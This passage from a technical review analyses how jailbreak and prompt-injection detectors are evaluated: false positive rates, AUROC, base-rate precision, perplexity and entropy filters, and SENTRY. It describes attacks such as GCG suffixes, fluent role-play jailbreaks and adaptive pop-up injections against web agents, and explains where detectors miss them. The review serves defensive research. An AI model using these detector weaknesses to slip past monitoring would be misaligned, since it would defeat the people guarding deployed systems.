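Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the detector receives. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks). With 2% of sessions attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. So a false positive rate measured on one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

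One injection detector tested in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) scored above 0.98 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. For the three kinds of detector that Shire and Kim trained themselves, no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so a third is not an estimate of the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, though it may be closer to the rate for a company whose customers are security engineers.

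### What an AUROC leaves open

The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages over all possible thresholds, most of which produce far more false alarms than an operator could accept.

As an illustration, not a measurement of any real detector, suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d. Then

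AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to d = 2.20. To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be at 2.33, which is slightly above the average attack. More than half of the attacks therefore score too low, and the detection rate is

Φ(2.20 − 2.33) = about 45%

The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

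| False positive rate | Detection rate | Precision with one attack per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 71% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 45% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 16% |

This detector would have to flag 29% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of attacks. The detector in the chatbot example, which catches 95% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts, would need an AUROC of about 0.9975 under these assumptions.

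Real scores may not be normally distributed, and a detector with a lower AUROC can be more useful. If 60% of attacks score above every harmless prompt and the other 40% have the same score distribution as harmless prompts, the AUROC is only 0.80. Yet the detector catches about 60% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 45% in the illustration. Conversely, a detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch no attacks at false positive rates below 1%, because those rates take up only one hundredth of the width of the ROC plot.

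A detector's AUROC can rise while its detection rate at a low false positive rate falls. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested Sheltron, a small detector that screens what an agent's tools return. When Liu also gave it the user's request, its AUROC on one benchmark rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's developers hadn't documented this use, so the drop may not reflect badly on the detector itself. But anyone choosing between the two setups by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer than half as many attacks at that false positive rate.

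Even a detection rate reported at a fixed false positive rate can somewhat overstate how well a detector works. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless inputs used to measure the false positive rate. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, and new traffic may produce more false alarms than the traffic used to choose it.

### Zero false alarms in 60 runs

A false positive rate of 0% can simply mean that the test was small. If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

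f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60 this is 4.9%, so zero false alarms in 60 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. A simple approximation is 3/n. In the chatbot example, a 5% rate would mean nearly 50,000 false alarms.

The number 60 comes from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that operate websites for a user. The attacker puts a pop-up on the page with an ordinary message, such as a notice that the session has expired. Its button leads to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a malicious download. Computer-use agents saw only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also got a list of the page's buttons and fields. An adaptive attacker could revise each pop-up over up to ten rounds of feedback from the defence. Against this attacker, about 92% of runs on average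 ended in compromise for both types of agent.

To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues tested two harmless versions of each of ten websites, a clean page and one with a cookie banner. They ran each page three times, which gives 60 runs per defence and agent type, and none of the detectors raised an alarm. But the 60 runs came from only 20 pages. If the three runs of a page always gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the data would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. If the two versions of a website also always gave the same result, there would be ten independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 26%.

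Three of the detectors raised no alarms on the standard attack pages either, so their false positive rate of zero doesn't show that they can tell attacks from harmless runs. DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's task, did raise alarms, but it stopped 43 of the 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Adaptive attacks on the browser-use agent still succeeded in 74% of runs, so DeAction interrupted most of that agent's harmless runs and missed most of the adaptive attacks.

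Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent harmless trials with no false alarms, and few tests are that large. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so they report a false positive rate of at most 0.4%, not zero. If 2% of sessions are attacked, the detector's precision could therefore be as low as 77%.

### A defence that stopped every attack

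Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix one of the detectors, WARD-2B, by training it further on their attack pages. Here they used a different set of harmless pages, in which the pop-up contained a legitimate notice and did not lead to anything malicious.

| Agent type | Compromise before | Compromise after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 91.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 38.9% |
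| Browser use | 87.0% | 0% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

False alarms also rose on harmless pop-ups in a second benchmark, from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%. The false alarms suggest that the detector had partly learned to treat pop-ups themselves as attacks. Compromise rates don't count false alarms, so on their own they would make the problem look solved.

The effect on users would depend on how often they encounter pop-ups. If one page in 20 had one, and the detector made no mistakes elsewhere, the browser-use rate of 76.7% would mean a false alarm on about 3.8% of pages. An agent that visits 20 pages per task would then be stopped in a little over half of its tasks. The 0% result, like the starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0%, is for fixed attack pages, so it is not evidence about an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

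### Jailbreak classifiers as hypothesis tests

Hypothesis testing is a standard way to control false positives. The null hypothesis here is that the prompt is harmless, and the test rejects it only if the evidence would be sufficiently unusual for a harmless prompt. Wrongly rejecting it is a type I error, which here means a false positive. A test at the 5% level is supposed to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts.

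Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, checked whether five production classifiers behave this way: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The audit used 150 harmless prompts and paraphrases of them. If a prompt is statistically interchangeable with its paraphrases, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. With 19 paraphrases, the original should rank first one time in 20, so flagging it only when it ranks first would give a false positive rate of 5%. The observed ranks were far from evenly spread. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

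Punjabi then calibrated the thresholds using paraphrases. This reduced the false positive rate to between 11% and 23%, but detection on a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%, and the other four classifiers detected 10–14%. Flagging 12% of prompts at random would give a detection rate and a false positive rate of 12%, so those four were doing little better than chance at the new thresholds.

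The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of safe requests that look unsafe, so everyday traffic should cause fewer false alarms. The rates are also uncertain by several percentage points because there were only 150 starting prompts. Even so, a classifier that caught all the jailbreaks at its default threshold may have done so by flagging a large share of all prompts, including harmless ones.

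### Testing traffic in batches

An operator could check whether a whole batch of traffic looks different from normal, instead of judging each prompt alone. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes doing this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Here the collections are the target model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing prompts) for the incoming batch and for reference traffic known to contain no attacks. The paper tests batches because some attackers revise a jailbreak repeatedly until it gets past checks on single prompts. On one jailbreak dataset, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

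Testing prompts in batches reduces false alarms because the detector makes far fewer decisions. Someone who tests one batch an hour, with a 1% false positive rate per batch, can expect fewer than two false alarms a week, compared with 9,990 from testing the million prompts separately.

The difficulty is that harmless traffic dilutes the attacks. Return to the normal distributions above, and suppose the operator simply compares the batch's average score with the usual average. If a share π of the batch are attacks, the average rises by πd, while the random error in the average is 1/√n for n prompts. The batch is as easy to tell from normal traffic as a single attack is from a single harmless prompt when

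πd√n = d, so n = 1/π²

With one attack per 1,000 prompts, a test based on the batch average needs a million prompts to reach even a 45% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. A test that uses more information than the average should do better, but the low share of attacks will weaken it too. Grouping prompts by account helps much more. If half the prompts from one account are attacks, four prompts give the same 45% detection rate, and 20 raise it above 99%.

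After a batch alarm, the operator still has to find the offending prompts, although the proposed test does identify which features of the hidden states differ. Harmless changes, such as a surge of users writing in a new language, could also make a batch look abnormal. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies detectors that accumulate evidence over a stream of prompts to notice a new source of jailbreaks. If the new source produces the same distribution of scores as a known source, no detector that relies on those scores can tell them apart, however much evidence it accumulates.

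### What a flag costs

These false alarms matter less if each one takes little time or money to check. In the chatbot example, about 9% of the 10,940 alerts are correct. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes more than 900 hours. If another model checks each alert for half a cent instead, the total cost is about $55.

False positives do more harm when the detector blocks content, because they interrupt users' tasks. An agent usually reads several tool outputs per task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. In Liu's tests, a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one benchmark, which would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message saying that a password had been updated. Even a 1% false positive rate would stop about 39% of tasks with 50 independent outputs.

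At 9% precision there are about 10.5 false alarms for each attack caught, so blocking is worthwhile only if stopping one attack prevents more harm than 10.5 wrongful interruptions cause. That may well be true for a large bank transfer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar comparison between calling a customer back before such a transfer and blocking routine calls. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common and precision therefore higher.

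The best evidence that a high false positive rate can be tolerable comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the target model's internal activations and needs very little compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Used alone at that threshold, the probe would have blocked an intolerable share of traffic. The 0.05% is not a false positive rate, because the refusals include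 any real attacks, and one can't calculate the precision without knowing how many of the 500 were justified.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set two thresholds on a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. Only the prompts in between get a second check, from a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using that model less than 10% of the time.

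How expensive may the second check be? If the first check costs c₁ per input and sends a share b of harmless traffic to a second check costing c₂, the average cost per harmless input is

c₁ + b × c₂

The second check becomes the larger expense once c₂ exceeds c₁/b. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on web servers, calculates this threshold for several values of b, the share of harmless traffic sent on to the second check. When b is 5%, the threshold is reached when one second check costs as much as 20 first checks. At 1% the threshold is 100 first checks, and at 0.1% it is 1,000.

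A second check improves precision only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts, and the second catches 95% and flags 1%. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two err independently, their rates multiply. Together they would catch 90% of attacks and flag 0.05% of harmless prompts, raising precision in the chatbot example from 1.9% to 64%. If the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes, precision stays at 1.9%. Two models from the same family with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a second check works better if it uses a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's pairing has some support here, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other.

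The second check also can't catch an attack that the first one doesn't pass on. In one arrangement tested in *Escalate or Close*, a set of rules forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic to a better model. The rules gave 80% of login-bypass attacks a score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless traffic, and the system escalated only 29% of all login-bypass attacks.

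## Experiments that measure uncertainty while the model reads the prompt

A language model computes probabilities for the text it reads as well as the text it writes, so a detector can use these probabilities to check a prompt before the model answers. Researchers first tried this against jailbreaks in 2023, using perplexity to look for ones that resembled gibberish.

### Perplexity filters and garbled suffixes

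That year Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that jailbreaks a model by adding a suffix to a harmful request. It repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The search doesn't favor readable text, so the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 of these prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200. Correct English generally scores much lower. But some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, particularly very short ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*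 (2024), GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Alon and Kamfonas's best single threshold was about 1,000, so this typo alone would have triggered their filter.

The harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were mostly short, though, while the attacks were long because each added a suffix to a complete request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 garbled-suffix attacks, and their published scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless test prompts.

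Alon and Kamfonas's detector caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test, because such jailbreaks have about the same perplexity as ordinary text. Both authors acknowledge this limit, and a replication, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, found the same.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. By design, the filter let all of those requests through for the model's safety training to refuse. The filter stopped at least 99% of GCG attacks on each of five models. A second version scored ten tokens at a time, so that a long stretch of normal text couldn't dilute a garbled one.

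On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten harmless queries untenable, but they thought the filter could help choose which prompts to pass to other defences.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. When the search program had to keep perplexity low, its jailbreaks soon worked no better than the plain harmful request. The result was encouraging, but it depended on the search programs of 2023. Newer programs can write fluent suffixes, and people could already write fluent jailbreaks.

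### Why fluent jailbreaks pass

The cinema customer's careless-critic prompt is ordinary English with no surprising words. It is a jailbreak only because of what the cinema trained the chatbot to withhold, which perplexity doesn't measure. A long role-play may have lower perplexity than a short, honest question because the story gives the model more context for predicting each word.

An August 2026 audit found that a perplexity filter can fail completely on such prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. The prompts used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models and applied the detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of these records,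 and 346 successful jailbreaks passed it. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out 803 records.

The 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent records would. If the prompts are independent, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The 346 successes amount to about 69 per threshold, and 260 of them came from one model, Granite 4.1.

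The choice of prompts also made a low detection rate likely. Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so the audit tests the filter on the kind of attack Alon and Kamfonas had said it would miss. Pratap and colleagues also say that the attacks had perplexity at or below that of harmless prompts, but they give no perplexity figures for harmless prompts. The audit is therefore good evidence that a perplexity filter misses this kind of jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the jailbreaks look more normal than harmless text.

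### Following entropy along the prompt

A fluent attack might still change the model's uncertainty partway through a prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looked for such a change in attacks that add a suffix written by a search program to a harmful request. Some of the suffixes came from GCG, but most came from newer programs, several of which aim for readable text.

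For each of six models, the experiment compared 1,012 attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. The AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity was therefore close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.51, so any detector that did better had to use information other than whole-prompt perplexity.

Theirs starts from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions. It takes the median entropy over those tokens as normal and measures how much the entropy usually varies around it. Each token of the user's message then gets a score Z, which is positive if the entropy is above normal and negative if it is below. The detector keeps a running total W that can't fall below zero:

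new W = max(0, old W + Z)

The detector keeps a running total of the entropy Z scores and flags the prompt if the total crosses a threshold. A single surprising word has little effect, but a sustained rise in entropy adds up. For example, Z scores of 1, −1, 1, −1 never bring the total above 1, while scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 bring it to 4. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the model.

Adding up small deviations seems to matter more than which measure of uncertainty is used. Perplexity over short windows, with the best window size for each model, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts. On one model, Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also kept the running total but replaced entropy with the improbability of the token that actually came next, which is the quantity perplexity is based on. This raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92.

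The detector also raises too many false alarms to block prompts on its own. In a smaller test with different harmless prompts, it caught 84% of attacks but flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. At these rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 0.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. It works better for choosing which prompts a guard model should check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this cut calls to one guard model by 42% and lowered the detection rate from 85% to 82%.

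Length may be a problem here too, because a running total has more chances to climb in a long prompt. If the Z scores were independent noise around zero, the total's highest value would grow roughly with the square root of the length, so a prompt four times as long would score about twice as high. The attacks all have a suffix attached to a complete request, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the two groups on perplexity but not on length. On Llama-2-7B, none of the alarms on attacks came before the suffix. This suggests that the suffix causes them, but the suffix comes last, and a running total would tend to be highest near the end anyway.

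### Reading entropy at intermediate layers

Nikolenko and colleagues also follow entropy from token to token, but they measure it inside the model. A model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally turns only the last layer's output into probabilities. The logit lens applies that same step to an earlier layer's output, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such techniques, early layers usually spread their predictions over many tokens and later ones narrow them down.

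The lens is imprecise because an intermediate layer may organise its information differently from the last one. *TriLens* (2026), which uses the lens to detect hallucinations, also notes that the standard version first normalises the layer's numbers so that their overall size doesn't affect the prediction. Nikolenko and colleagues' published formula doesn't show this step. If they also left it out of the computation, a layer could appear more certain just because its numbers are larger.

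They applied the lens to eight layers in each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. At each layer, every prompt gives a sequence of entropies, one for each position. Suppose a short prompt gives

4.0, 3.5, 3.6, 3.0, 2.5

The average is 3.32, and the value falls in three of the four steps. Reversing the order leaves the average unchanged, but the value then falls in only one step. The average measures how uncertain the model is overall, while the trend measures whether it becomes more or less certain as it reads.

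Nikolenko and colleagues measure the trend in several ways. In the main text, they define monotonicity as the share of steps that move in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model (down for Llama and Qwen3, up for Gemma). Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, not just adjacent ones. In the example, the later entropy is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. If the same entropies appeared in reverse order, τ would be +0.8.

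They paired each of their three harmful sets (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with each of two harmless ones, making six pairs. The harmless sets were UltraChat, a collection of assistant conversations, and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. At a layer about 69% of the way through the model, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3, and 0.759 on Gemma. On Llama, one of the six pairs reached 0.999.

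Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend in entropy is informative, that its average level is much less so, and that the middle layers are the best place to measure it. The results in their appendix support these conclusions less clearly. At Llama's final layer, average entropy has an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.865 for monotonicity. On Gemma, even at the main layer, the highest single entropy in the prompt reaches 0.842, compared with 0.759 for monotonicity. Monotonicity on Llama already reaches 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, so the signal is not confined to the middle layers.

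### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The most informative result comes from changing the harmless prompts. JailbreakBench includes look-alike harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste". When Nikolenko and colleagues used these in place of the ordinary harmless prompts, the mean AUROC of monotonicity collapsed:

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
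|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. At 0.348, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen look-alike only about 35% of the time. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, Llama's AUROC was 0.090, so the score rated the harmless prompt as more harmful about 91% of the time.

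An operator has to choose one direction for the score across all traffic. Reversing it would raise the AUROC of 0.348 to 0.652, but would lower the AUROC on ordinary prompts from 0.941 to 0.059. An AUROC of 0.090 means the score strongly separates the two groups, but by some difference unrelated to which one is harmful.

Nikolenko and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the signal captures a prompt's structure rather than whether its meaning is harmful, and they call their work a diagnostic study, not a finished detector. They also argue that the collapse doesn't predict more false alarms in typical use, because most people send routine requests, which are easier to tell from harmful ones than the look-alikes are.

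That reply is reasonable for average ranking, but a few look-alikes could still cause most of the false alarms. The earlier example had a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks. If 2% of the harmless prompts are look-alikes, a threshold that catches half the attacks and flags half the look-alikes would give 500 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones from look-alikes alone. Such a threshold is plausible when the AUROC is below 0.5. Nikolenko and colleagues don't report false positive rates at any threshold, so we can't tell from their results how the score would perform on real traffic.

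### Is it the attack, or the form of the prompt?

Most of the harmful prompts are direct requests, like AdvBench's, with no attempt at a jailbreak, although the paper presents its results as being about jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues also didn't check whether any model complied, so the AUROCs don't measure how well the score detects successful attacks.

The score is unlikely to depend on a conflict between the prompt and the model's safety training. The Llama and Gemma versions are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had the later training that makes a chatbot refuse. Yet the base Llama model had the same mean AUROC as Qwen3, which has had that later training.

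The trend also differs in direction between models, with entropy tending to fall on Llama and Qwen3 and rise on Gemma. If harmful intent changed uncertainty in some general way, the direction might be expected to be the same in every model. Finding the direction requires labelled examples, so the method isn't entirely free of training. Guessing the wrong direction on Gemma would turn an AUROC of 0.759 into 0.241.

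Prompt length could explain a good deal of the result. The appendix defines monotonicity differently from the main text, as the upward movement in entropy divided by all movement, up and down. One of its examples is an eleven-word prompt with a score of 0.297, which can't be a share of a dozen or so steps, so the published scores seem to follow the appendix. That version can be rewritten as

score = ½ + (last entropy − first entropy) / (2 × total movement)

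Two prompts that begin and end with the same entropy can get quite different scores because one is longer. Total movement grows with every token, but the difference between the first and last entropy need not. Suppose entropy ends 3 lower than it began and moves by 1 per step on average. Over 10 steps the score is 0.35, which indicates a clear downward trend. Over 100 steps it is 0.485, which is nearly flat.

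Short, direct requests would then look harmful on Llama and Qwen3, and longer conversational prompts would look harmless. The four look-alikes that Nikolenko and colleagues list fit this pattern, since each has 8 to 11 words and a steep downward trend (τ between −0.64 and −0.69). The especially poor result for StrongREJECT also fits, since its requests tend to be longer than AdvBench's and would look less harmful than a short harmless question.

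Another figure in the appendix supports the same interpretation. On Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt has a mean AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, almost as high as that of monotonicity at the main layer. The model has done little processing by that stage, so the score is unlikely to reflect an understanding of harmful intent. It could easily reflect prompt length, because the maximum of a longer list tends to be higher. The mean AUROC is lower on the other models, at 0.819 for Qwen3 and 0.742 for Gemma.

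This evidence is circumstantial, and length probably isn't the whole story, since it doesn't explain why entropy rises on Gemma, for example. Wording, topic and tokenisation could also contribute. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length and tokenisation affect the entropy, and they leave comparisons with perplexity, length and topic to future work. Without a length baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.941 a word count alone would have achieved. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas had already found length useful enough to include in their classifier. Length can help detect one kind of attack, but it doesn't indicate intent, and a detector that relies on it may miss short attacks.

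A more direct test would use actual jailbreaks, with difficult harmless prompts as the control. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for detectors that read a model's internal state, using twelve families of jailbreak. One of the published attack sets repeated the same harmful request with different suffixes, so a detector could do well by recognising that request. The paper replaces it with a new set of 850 different requests.

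Experiments need a separate control for the form of a jailbreak. Hoffend (2025), a student, measured the distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but did not measure entropy. For plain harmful requests, this distance grew through most of the network and shrank by only 6–13% before the output. For jailbreaks, it peaked earlier and then shrank by 51%.

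One interpretation is that the model detects a jailbreak and later processing overrides that detection. Hoffend points out that the jailbreaks also had unusual formatting, such as fake system tags and role-play instructions, and may have had higher perplexity. The experiment didn't separate these possible causes. Hoffend suggests putting a harmless question, such as how to bake bread, inside the same kind of fake system tag. If that question produced the same pattern across the layers, the formatting would be enough to explain the pattern.

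## Experiments that measure uncertainty in the model's answer

Uncertainty in the model's answer should be more informative than the prompt's entropy, which can depend on length or formatting regardless of how the model responds. If the cinema's chatbot might either keep the ending secret or play the careless critic, that uncertainty should affect the first few words of its reply. Several groups have looked for this effect, and two of them reached nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they treated refused attacks differently.

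### How SENTRY scores an answer

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, propose a jailbreak detector called SENTRY. The target model first writes ten tokens of its answer, always choosing the most probable one. SENTRY searches the text for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot", and if it finds one, it treats the attack as having failed. It also computes a score from the ten tokens:

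score = w₁ × (−log p₁) + w₂ × (−log p₂) + … + w₁₀ × (−log p₁₀)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it wrote, and w₁ is a weight for how much that token matters to the meaning. To find the weight, SENTRY deletes the token from its sentence and measures how much the sentence's meaning changes. It then scales the ten weights so they add up to 1.

In an invented example, an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the score is 0.34. If the second token carries most of the meaning and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score rises to 0.49 because the least probable token now has the most weight.

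Rubenbauer and colleagues call this quantity entropy, but it uses only the probability of the token the model chose. It is therefore closer to the logarithm of the answer's perplexity than to predictive entropy, which covers the whole vocabulary. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 86%, and a score of 0.44 to about 64%.

Finally, SENTRY flags an answer if its score is above the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks, which helps operators who don't know what the next jailbreak will look like. The method also needs little access to the model, since some commercial interfaces return the probabilities of the chosen tokens. However, Rubenbauer and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters.

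### The main test

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful requests and 50 harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, the average uncertainty score (taken over the middle half of each group) was 0.15 for the harmless prompts, 0.12 for the plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for the disguised ones. The model's uncertainty was therefore about as low when it refused a harmful request as when it answered a harmless one, and much higher when a jailbreak had succeeded.

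For comparison, Rubenbauer and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta, on the same answers:

| Target model | SENTRY precision | SENTRY recall | Llama Guard precision | Llama Guard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
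| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

SENTRY caught far more attacks than Llama Guard on every model except Vicuna. But the comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage, because it also had only ten tokens to read. That might be as little as "Of course! The film ends with the detective". Rubenbauer and colleagues accept that Llama Guard needs a good deal of text to work properly. Its recall of 0.02 on Llama 2 is therefore almost no guide to how it would do on complete answers.

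Llama Guard's alerts were also more reliable. On Llama 3 8B, the published figures work out to 50 attacks caught and 19 false alarms for SENTRY, against 25 attacks caught and 4 false alarms for Llama Guard. Dividing each detection rate by its false positive rate gives about 5 for SENTRY and 12.5 for Llama Guard, so a Llama Guard alert was more than twice as strong an indication of an attack. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold would presumably catch more attacks, but the test didn't compare the two at the same false positive rate.

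Weighting by importance helped on some models but not others. Without it, precision on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.72 to 0.53 at the same recall. The weights made no difference on Llama 2, and the unweighted score did better on Vicuna, with a recall of 0.60.

A second test used 600 prompts based on XSTest, with 200 in each of the three groups. It was harder than the first because XSTest's harmless prompts look unsafe, but SENTRY still did fairly well. Its F1 for detecting attacks on Llama 3 8B was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for Llama Guard. Together, SENTRY's F1 scores for attacks and non-attacks imply about 93 mistakes in the 600 answers. If the disguised prompts all succeeded and nothing else counted as an attack, nearly all of the mistakes were false alarms, and SENTRY wrongly flagged more than 20% of the non-attacks.

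### A threshold that flags a quarter of harmless prompts

Rubenbauer and colleagues deliberately accepted a false positive rate of that size to catch more attacks. They set the threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it, however well the score distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts.

False alerts make up a much larger share of SENTRY's alerts on realistic traffic, where attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and SENTRY catches every one, a million prompts produce 1,000 correct alerts and about 250,000 false ones, a precision of 0.4%. The 72% precision on Llama 3 8B comes from a test in which a third of the prompts were successful attacks.

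The rate could also be well above a quarter, because 50 prompts are few to set a threshold with. Rubenbauer and colleagues checked this by scoring 2,000 further prompts on Llama 3 8B:

| Harmless prompts | 25th percentile | Average of middle half | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the main test | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 in the larger sample | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

They conclude that the values from 50 prompts generalise fairly well, but the original threshold of 0.21 is lower than the average score in the larger sample, so it would probably flag more than half of those prompts. Some of them may have been harmful requests that the model answered, since the only filter was a search for refusal phrases, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

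Raising the threshold to 0.34 would bring the false positive rate on the larger sample back down to a quarter. But SENTRY would then miss slightly more than a quarter of the disguised prompts in the main test, instead of none, because a quarter of them scored 0.33 or less.

### Fifty requests in one disguise

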